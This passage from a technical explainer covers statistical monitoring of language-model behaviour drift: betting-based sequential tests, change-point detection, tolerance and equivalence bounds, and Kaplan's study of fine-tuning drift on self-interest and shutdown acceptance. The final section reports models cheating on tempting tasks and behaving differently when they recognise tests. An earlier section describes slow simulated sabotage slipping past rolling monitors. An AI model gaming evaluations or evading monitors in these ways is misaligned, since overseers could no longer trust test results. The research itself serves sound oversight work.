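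The main weakness of this approach is that it tests each batch alone. Suppose an update raises the expected z score of every hourly batch from 0 to 1. A batch will cross the strict threshold about once every 4,900 hours, an average wait of nearly seven months. Pooling 29 hours of batches would give an 80% chance of crossing the same threshold.

Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but monitoring requires a decision as each one arrives. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes LORD, a family of methods that can control the rate under this constraint. LORD starts with a small error budget and gives each test a fraction of it, and the fractions add up to one. Each alarm raises the significance levels of later tests.

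Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't help much with a single stable endpoint. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so controlling the rate means keeping the chance of any alarm low. Until the first alarm, the average significance level over a year of hourly tests can't exceed the starting budget divided by 8,760, which is at least as strict as the fixed level above.

LORD is more useful to a team that watches hundreds of endpoints, many of which change. But a changed endpoint can keep producing correct alarms every hour until someone updates its reference batch. With a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, 95 such alarms from one endpoint allow five false ones elsewhere. Tests that share a reference batch also depend on one another, however far apart they are. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends LORD's guarantee beyond independent p-values,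 but only to some that depend positively on their neighbours.

### Testing by betting

A sequential test combines evidence from successive batches, and its false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how often the observer checks the results. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler betting against the null hypothesis.

Suppose an observer sends each prompt to an old and a new version of a system. As in McNemar's test, only the pairs in which exactly one version refuses count, and these are equally likely to go either way if nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each such pair, stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the new version having refused. A win multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. After $n$ pairs with $a$ wins, the wealth is

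$$W_n = (1+\lambda)^a(1-\lambda)^{n-a}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 therefore has an average wealth of at most 1. That average is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so this probability is at most 1/20. More generally, by Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1, can't grow on average and never becomes negative has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. Rejecting equality at that point gives a test with level $\alpha$, no matter when the observer decides to stop. Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process.

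If 40 of 60 such pairs go against the new version and the gambler stakes a third of the wealth each time, the final wealth is $(4/3)^{40}(2/3)^{20}$, or about 30. This is above the threshold of 20, so the test rejects equality at the 5% level. Other stakes would have given different results:

| Stake | Wealth after 40 wins and 20 losses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 20% | 17 |
| 33% | 30 |
| 50% | 11 |
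| 60% | 1.6 |

A third is the best stake for this record, but the gambler has to choose it without knowing the outcome. One solution is to divide the starting wealth among many stakes. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) does this to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by less than a stated tolerance. In the refusal example, spreading the wealth evenly over all stakes from 0 to 100% gives a final wealth of about 9, which isn't enough to reject. Splitting it between a bet on more refusals and an equal bet on fewer would give about 15.

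Even with the best stake, the freedom to stop at any time weakens the evidence from a given sample. For 40 of 60, the ordinary one-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.007, while the corresponding figure from betting is 1/30, or 0.033. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) states that e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed in advance. They are better suited to monitoring with no planned end.

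If the logarithm of the wealth grows by $g$ per pair on average, the test rejects after about $\ln(1/\alpha)/g$ pairs. When two thirds of the pairs go against the new version and the stake is a third of the wealth, $g$ is about 0.057, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the test takes about 53 pairs. Weidener and colleagues found a more one-sided change between two Claude releases, where 112 pairs went one way and one went the other. A change like that would take 11 to 13 pairs.

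### What makes the bets fair

The guarantee requires each pair to be equally likely to go either way under the null hypothesis, given everything the observer has already seen. The observer must choose the stake before seeing the pair and can't stake more than the current wealth. Within these limits, the observer may use earlier results to change the stake, choose the next prompts or decide when to stop.

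Caching can break the first condition. Suppose a service stores a refusal from one request and an answer from the other, then returns this pair eleven times. If the refusal is on the new version's side, a gambler who starts with 1 and bets a third of their wealth each time ends with about 24. Even if the system hasn't changed, the refusal would be on that side in half of such cached pairs.

The observer also needs responses from the old version, which may be unavailable after a silent update. Stored responses can be used instead, but each only once, because the first comparison shows the observer whether the stored response was a refusal, and therefore which way any later disagreement would go.

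### The behavioural shift test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to scores between 0 and 1, such as the toxicity of a response. For each prompt $t$, the auditor collects a response from the baseline model and one from the current model, and scores them as $b_t$ and $b'_t$. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score to a number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The auditor then updates the wealth:

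$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\delta}}.$$

If the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise the auditor retrains the network on all the scores so far and moves on to the next prompt. The network learns which scores have become more or less common, so the auditor doesn't have to specify the direction of the change in advance.

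The tolerance $\delta$ allows for small differences between the two models, which Richter and colleagues measure by the largest average gap in $\phi$ that any permitted network could produce. This distance is at most half the l1 distance between the two distributions of scores. If this distance is no larger than $\delta$, the numerator averages at most $1+\delta$, which is at most $e^\delta$, so the wealth can't grow on average.

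However, dividing by $e^\delta$ can also make the test miss differences well above the tolerance. Suppose each score is 0 or 1, the tolerance is 0.02, and an update raises the share of 1s from 50% to 60%. The distance is then almost 0.1, nearly five times the tolerance, but even the best bets grow by only about 0.010 per prompt before the division. After the division, the wealth would tend to shrink, and the test would usually miss the update. The proof that the test eventually detects a change therefore assumes that the network's bets still grow after the division.

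The first experiment used a tolerance of zero. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. They compared each version with its original on up to 2,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, in batches of 100. The test detected even the closest versions of Llama almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 runs for each model.

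Next they trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks and set a tolerance of 0.0038, the estimated distance that a change in sampling settings produced. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five models every time. The most toxic of the five, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

The test needed far fewer prompts to detect a large difference. When comparing translations by Llama 3 and Aya 23 8B, with a tolerance of 0.0072, it detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya averaged 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality, and Llama averaged 0.168. Richter and colleagues caution that the test is not designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that affects only a few prompts.

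### Detecting when a change happens

The tests above compare a current system with a baseline. Change-point detection instead monitors a stream of outputs whose distribution may change at an unknown time, and is designed to raise an alarm soon after the change.

A gambler who starts betting long before the change takes longer to detect it. If the gambler stakes a third of their current wealth on each pair, they lose about 6% of it per fair pair in a typical run, so after 100 fair pairs about 1/360 of the starting wealth is left. If two thirds of later pairs go against the new version, the gambler then needs about 157 pairs to reach 20 times the starting wealth, compared with 53 for a gambler who started at the change.

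CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, prevents old losses from hiding a new run of wins by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls lower. In terms of logarithms, it adds 0.288 for each win, subtracts 0.405 for each loss, and never lets the total fall below zero.

Resetting the test invalidates the guarantee of at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, because the number of resets is unlimited and each one gives the test another chance to raise one. Change-point methods therefore usually control the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm if nothing changes. Independent tests at the 5% level have an average run length of 20 tests. The other main measure is the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

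*Beyond boundaries* (2024) notes that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has nearly the shortest possible worst-case delay when the required average run length is large. In the refusal example, an average run length of 8,760 pairs means a delay of about 160 pairs. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 41 pairs to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length.

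These results assume that the observer knows the distributions before and after the change. When they are unknown, the observer often has to set the threshold using streams known to contain no change. Li calibrated a method related to CUSUM this way, and it stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected a real change in an AI judge only 8% of the time.

An e-detector extends betting to change-point detection. In one version, a new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins at every step, and all the gamblers place the same bet. If $r_t$ is the return on that bet, their total wealth is

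$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

If nothing has changed, the expected total after $t$ steps is at most $t$. *E-detectors* (2022) uses this to show that with an alarm threshold of $A$, the average run length is at least $A$ steps. An hourly monitor with a threshold of 8,760 would therefore run for at least a year, on average, before a false alarm.

A bound on only the average time to a false alarm would still allow many early ones, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. For example, a monitor that raised its first false alarm within an hour half the time and after two years the other half would average a year. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) rules this out for the e-detector above by proving that its chance of a false alarm within the first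 $t$ steps is at most $t/A$. For the hourly monitor, that is at most 1.9% in the first week.

### Monitoring-by-betting for text

Using an e-detector requires knowing what return to expect from an unchanged system, and for free text nobody knows this exactly. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimate it from a calibration set collected before monitoring starts. Unlike Richter's test, their method doesn't need the old system to answer each new prompt.

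At each step, the method uses past outputs to guess when a change happened and what changed. It trains a classifier to separate outputs from before and after the guessed time, then uses it to score the next output. The bet's return is that score minus the average score in the calibration set. The classifier can use embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text, or yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes. To keep the bets fair, the classifier must not learn from the calibration set.

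Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length meets its target in the limit as the calibration set grows. In their experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough. But an average over many calibration sets can hide a problem with one of them. Suppose the method keeps using a question that gets a "yes" for half of all outputs, but for only 12 of the 30 calibration examples. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an unchanged system would then increase the gamblers' wealth by about 2% per output, and a threshold of 8,760 would give a false alarm within a few hundred outputs. About 18% of calibration sets would have 12 or fewer yeses. Sets with too many yeses would make this false alarm very unlikely, so the average could still look satisfactory. A monitor meant to run for a year needs far more than 30 calibration examples.

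In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Of the practical methods, the version that used a language model's questions detected this shift fastest, and it found questions directly about ambiance. A fixed monitor given a text description of the right topic was slower because the description poorly predicted how the embeddings would change.

The method also worked on AI-drafted clinical notes and doctors' edits to them at a San Francisco hospital, using streams from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Here embeddings, alone or combined with questions, detected the change fastest, probably because the update had altered the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the change by showing that doctors were making fewer edits to remove unnecessary content.

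### Fixed and rolling references

A monitor can compare each new batch with a fixed reference batch or with a rolling reference that moves forward in time. A rolling reference can miss slow drift because each comparison includes only a small part of the change.

Suppose the refusal rate starts at 3% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, to 8.2% after a year. The l1 distance between consecutive weeks is 0.002. With 2,000 responses per batch, a 5% test comparing the first two weeks would detect the rise about 5.4% of the time, barely more often than it would give a false alarm. After half a year, comparing the current batch with the original would give an expected $z$ of about 4.

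*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows the same effect in simulations of AI agents that learn from one another. Fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned new facts, while limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly avoided this. The researchers then made one agent replace a growing share of its answers with a set phrase, up to 75%. The rolling limits caught the change when it took 10 steps but mostly missed it when it took 800. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate change and missing slow sabotage.

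Even with a fixed reference, averaging over too long a period can delay detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, and the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 15%. The average takes another 1,000 steps to rise by 5 points, and the test can't be expected to raise an alarm before then, however many responses it has at each step.

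A fixed reference also brings the same sampling error into every later test. If its refusal rate is two standard errors above or below the true rate, later tests at the 5% level with batches of the same size will give false alarms about 22% of the time. A larger reference batch reduces this risk.

Using both kinds of reference covers sudden and gradual changes. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for product search and recommendations at the retailer Target that checks for sudden and gradual changes separately. After accepting a legitimate change, a team has to choose a new reference, or comparisons with the old one will keep raising alarms. But a reference replaced after every accepted update becomes a rolling reference, so the team should also keep the original batch and occasionally compare the current system with it.

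## What a detected change, or no detected change, establishes

A test that rejects equality gives evidence that two output distributions differ, but the difference may be too small to matter. Suppose a routine software change raises an assistant's refusal rate from 3.00% to 3.05%. With 2,000 responses per batch, a test at the 5% level would reject equality barely more often than if nothing had changed. With a million per batch, it would reject more than half the time. Commercial endpoints rarely stay exactly constant, so a large enough comparison will nearly always detect a difference.

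If a test detects no change, the system may be stable, or the batches may be too small to show a change that users would care about.

### Tolerating a small distance

A tolerant closeness test should accept when the l1 distance between the two distributions is at most $\epsilon_1$ and reject when it is at least $\epsilon_2$. Its output is not guaranteed for distances in between.

Raising the threshold of an ordinary closeness test doesn't achieve this. Suppose each batch has 21,700 responses, and an update replaces one token of probability 0.5% with a synonym. The l1 distance is only 0.01, but the expected value of $Z$, the statistic of Chan and colleagues, rises by about 215. Now suppose all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely, and an update makes half of them 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely. The l1 distance is 0.2, but the expected value of $Z$ rises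 by only about 66, so no threshold on $Z$ can accept the synonym and reject the larger change.

Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out what tolerance costs. Up to constants, their test needs

$$\max\left(\frac{k^{2/3}}{\epsilon_2^{4/3}},\frac{k^{1/2}}{\epsilon_2^2}\right) + k\,\max\left(\frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_2^2},\left(\frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_2^2}\right)^2\right)$$

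responses per batch. The first term is the ordinary requirement for closeness testing, and the second is the price of tolerance. They also prove that no test can reduce the second term by more than a factor of about $\log k$. For Llama 3's vocabulary and $\epsilon_2 = 0.2$, the ordinary requirement is about 21,700 before constants, and tolerance adds the following:

| Tolerated distance $\epsilon_1$ | Extra responses, lower bound | Extra responses, their test |
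|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 270 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,700 | 32,000 |
| 0.05 | 17,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 68,000 | 802,000 |

A very small tolerance barely increases the number of responses needed. Tolerating half of $\epsilon_2$ takes about a quarter as many responses as learning the whole distribution, which takes about 3.2 million. When both distances are constants and $k$ grows, tolerance raises the requirement from order $k^{2/3}$ to order $k/\log k$, as Gregory and Paul Valiant had already shown.

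The number of extra samples depends on $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2^2$. Canonne and colleagues call this surprising, since the natural guess would be $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$. Halving both distances, from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.1, leaves their ratio unchanged but quadruples the number of extra samples in the last row.

Their statistic has the same numerator as $Z$. They estimate the denominators from separate responses and include an estimate of $|p_i - q_i|$ in them, which limits how much one large change can contribute to the statistic. The analyst doesn't have to supply $\epsilon_1$. For a given $\epsilon_2$, the test tolerates as large a difference as the batch size allows.

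The statistic $Z_2/m^2$ is an unbiased estimate of the squared l2 distance, so an analyst can make the test tolerate small differences by raising its threshold. Chan and colleagues prove that telling an l2 distance of at most $\epsilon$ from one of at least $2\epsilon$ takes no more responses than testing for exact equality, up to a constant factor. The drawback is that l2 distance can stay tiny while most of a vocabulary changes.

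### Bounding a change that a test did not detect

With only a few categories, an analyst can estimate each rate directly and bound the change with a confidence interval. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the change is at least as large as a chosen margin $\Delta$ in either direction, so rejecting it supports the claim that the change is smaller. The usual method runs one-sided 5% tests against $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, which amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between them.

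Suppose an assistant refuses 60 of 2,000 requests in one batch and 62 of 2,000 in the next. The observed rise is 0.1 percentage points and its standard error is 0.54 points, so the 90% interval is

$$0.1 \pm 1.645 \times 0.54, \text{ or } -0.8 \text{ to } +1.0 \text{ points}.$$

These nearly equal counts still can't rule out a rise from 3% to almost 4%, which would mean a third more refusals.

Showing that a rate has stayed within a narrow margin takes many responses. If the true refusal rate stays at 3%, a test needs about 5,000 responses per batch to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate moved by less than 1 percentage point. For a margin of half a point, it needs about 20,000.

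When a batch contains no refusals, the normal approximation fails, but an exact upper bound on the refusal rate is easy to calculate. If the true rate were $p$, $m$ independent responses would contain no refusals with probability $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about $3/m$. In the HealMed medical benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash refused none of 3,600 requests, so its refusal rate on requests like these could be as high as 0.083% at that confidence level.

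A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If two batches of a million responses each have refusal rates of 3.00% and 3.05%, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points. The data then support concluding both that the rate changed and that it changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Someone has to decide how many extra refusals would matter, preferably before seeing the data, because this margin can't be derived statistically. It is hard to set a margin on a distance between whole distributions, because even in Gao and colleagues' experiments, kernel distance explained only 39% of the variation in programming accuracy. A tight bound on the change in refusals doesn't limit how much the other responses have changed.

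### Measuring drift in known doses

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied equivalence bounds to behavior that matters for safety. Kaplan uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and "drift" for any change in them. The study covered two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which has a reasoning phase that users can switch off, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which always answers directly.

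Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions had six paraphrases. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, without paraphrases. A larger model labelled every reply, and the main measure was the percentage of aligned answers.

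A pilot run covered seven kinds of behavior. The harmful fine-tune's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its answers to self-interest questions became about 18 points less aligned. A category chosen for its large effect tends to show a smaller one on new data, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study. The estimated drop in self-interest alignment was then 12 points.

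Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that was subtly harmful. The reference was always the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so any difference between the two comes from the harmful content, sampling error or variation between training runs.

Every version of a model answered every question twice, so Kaplan could compare each version with itself. On self-interest, the average difference over these 40 comparisons was 0.6 points, and a typical single difference was about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, which matches the 5% expected when there is no real difference. Errors by the labelling model accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better labelling model.

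Kaplan computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Correlation among the paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three. In the worst case, 180 replies carry about as much information as 60 independent ones.

The smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the sample-size formula for refusals. On self-interest, that was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied little because about 95% of them were aligned. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shifts were 11 to 23 points. Detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

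These are the changes in the percentage of aligned self-interest answers:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and the model's internal activations shifted too. At 75% harmful answers, an activation measure associated with power-seeking had made 71% of its full shift. But that measure is a poor indicator of harm by itself, because training on correct advice had already moved it about twice as far as the harmful content later did.

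With reasoning on, the 90% interval at 75% harmful lay within 2.9 points of zero. This equivalence bound is evidence of stability only for answers given after reasoning. It also leaves out differences between servers, on which the unmodified model's readings varied by up to about 3 points. Allowing for a further 3 points would raise the bound to nearly 6, above the 5-point reference that Kaplan used. For the 25% dose with reasoning off, the bound was 9.2 points, so that result can't establish stability even without an allowance for server differences.

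Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. At 75% harmful, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with reasoning capped at 256 tokens, which usually cut it off before it finished. With repeated dots or a repeated sentence filling the same space, the drift was 15 points, compared with 23 without filler in that run. It is less certain that filler reduces the drift, since only one of four comparisons with no reasoning was statistically significant.

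An exploratory check found little sign that the model reached a bad answer in its reasoning and then concealed it. At 75% harmful, misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies.

Reasoning pushes every version towards 100% aligned answers, which leaves less room for differences. This ceiling only partly explains the smaller gap, because if reasoning raised the log-odds of an aligned answer equally in both versions, a gap of 30 points with reasoning off would still be about 12 points with it on, not 1. Kaplan suggests that the training changed direct answers more than answers after reasoning, because the training examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

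How Kaplan handled unfinished replies also affected the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When a cap of 4,096 reasoning tokens forced an answer instead, a drift of about 4 points was detectable at 75% harmful. In a separate test, Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the unmodified Qwen. The model's aligned rate didn't move, but it left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. Counting "no answer" as a category would have revealed this change.

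The study doesn't show how often providers' own updates cause such drift. Kaplan tested only deliberate fine-tuning of two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the result for each dose between 75% and 100% comes from one training run.

### Finding the cause

Kaplan knew the cause of each shift because the experiment introduced it. An observer outside a company sees only the shift, and the cause could be any part of the system or, in live traffic, a change in what users ask. Besides weights, system prompts, filters and routing, Abraham and Bucknall list retrieval components, tool access and inference budgets, which limit how much computation a model may use for an answer. None of the nine companies they studied discloses in its API responses which route a request took.

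Changing the inference budget alone can have a large effect on a model's outputs. Kaplan's 75% fine-tune gave aligned self-interest answers about 95% of the time with reasoning on and about 57% with it off. A provider that switched off reasoning to save money could therefore lower that rate by about 38 points without changing the weights.

Comparisons that hold some of these things fixed can narrow down the cause:

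| What the observer finds | More likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Live traffic changed, but answers to fixed prompts did not | Different users or requests, or a change the fixed prompts don't cover |
| The chatbot changed, but the API did not | The chatbot's system prompt, filter or routing |
| A general model name changed, but a dated version did not | The provider pointed the general name at another version |
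| One host of an open model changed, but the others did not | That host's software, numerical precision or routing |

Grok's scores for the ethnonationalist claim fit the second row, since they rose sharply on the website while the API's average stayed the same. This makes it less likely that both received the same new weights, but the website could also have switched to another model. Even a controlled comparison can't rule out two changes made on the same day. Rejecting equality also doesn't prove that a provider substituted a different model, because a neutral system prompt alone can trigger a fingerprint test.

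These comparisons require testing whether the two changes differ from each other. Suppose refusals rise from 60 to 90 of 2,000 in the chatbot and from 60 to 75 of 2,000 in the API. The rises are 1.5 and 0.75 percentage points, and their difference has a standard error of 0.83 points. The p-value for that difference is about 0.37, which is no real evidence that the chatbot changed more. Testing each rise separately gives p-values of about 0.01 for the chatbot and 0.19 for the API, but those results don't show that only the chatbot changed.

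The choice of control also determines which cause a comparison can identify. In exploratory comparisons, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. A company that compared its fine-tuned model only with the original might blame harmful advice in its training data for a drop in refusals that fine-tuning itself caused. Kaplan recommends training a second version without the questionable data and running both on the same server.

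A provider can separate the causes of a detected change, which outsiders usually can't do. If an update changed both the weights and the system prompt, the provider can run all four combinations of old and new weights and prompts on the same requests. It can then see how much each change contributes, and whether the new prompt's effect on the outputs differs between the old and new weights.

### From probes to ordinary use

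A bound from fixed prompts applies only to those prompts. Suppose they represent the topics that make up 90% of traffic, and the observer has shown that the refusal rate on those topics rose by at most 1 percentage point. The overall rate could still have risen by up to 10.9 points if the system used to answer every request in the other 10% and now refuses them all. If the prompts are instead drawn at random from recent user requests, the bound covers all traffic, apart from sampling error, as long as users keep asking similar questions.

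A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An evaluator can have another AI model read the first model's reasoning for signs of this, but such checks may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge using readings of the model's internal state found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Without one, evaluators who find a high rate of awareness have reason to doubt a test result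 but can't correct it.

Models don't always look safer in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did, in opposite directions depending on whether that information was correct.

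In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in 7% when a sentence added to the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. This may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

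If a model's awareness of being tested affects both batches equally, it doesn't cause false alarms in a two-sample test, but it can still hide a change that appears only in real use. A change in awareness can also look like a change in conduct. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and 7% when it does, and an update raises the share of probes it recognises from 20% to 80%. Cheating on the probes would fall from about 29% to about 12%. The two-sample test would correctly detect a change in the answers, but users would see no improvement.

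Kaplan also checked for this problem. Two AI judges rated the study's questions about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. Across the 30 self-interest questions, this rating had almost no correlation with drift. That is mildly reassuring, but with only 30 questions, a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction could easily be missed, and the study had no real user requests for comparison.

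Several companies and researchers now use more than fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining them with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. An observer with access to logs can replay a random sample of real requests to the old and new versions, collect several responses to each request from both, and compare the resulting shift with the shift on the probes. A replay of a single text request can be identical to what the user sent, so the model has no extra clue that it is a test. An agent's task is harder to reproduce because the files, websites and people involved also have to look real.
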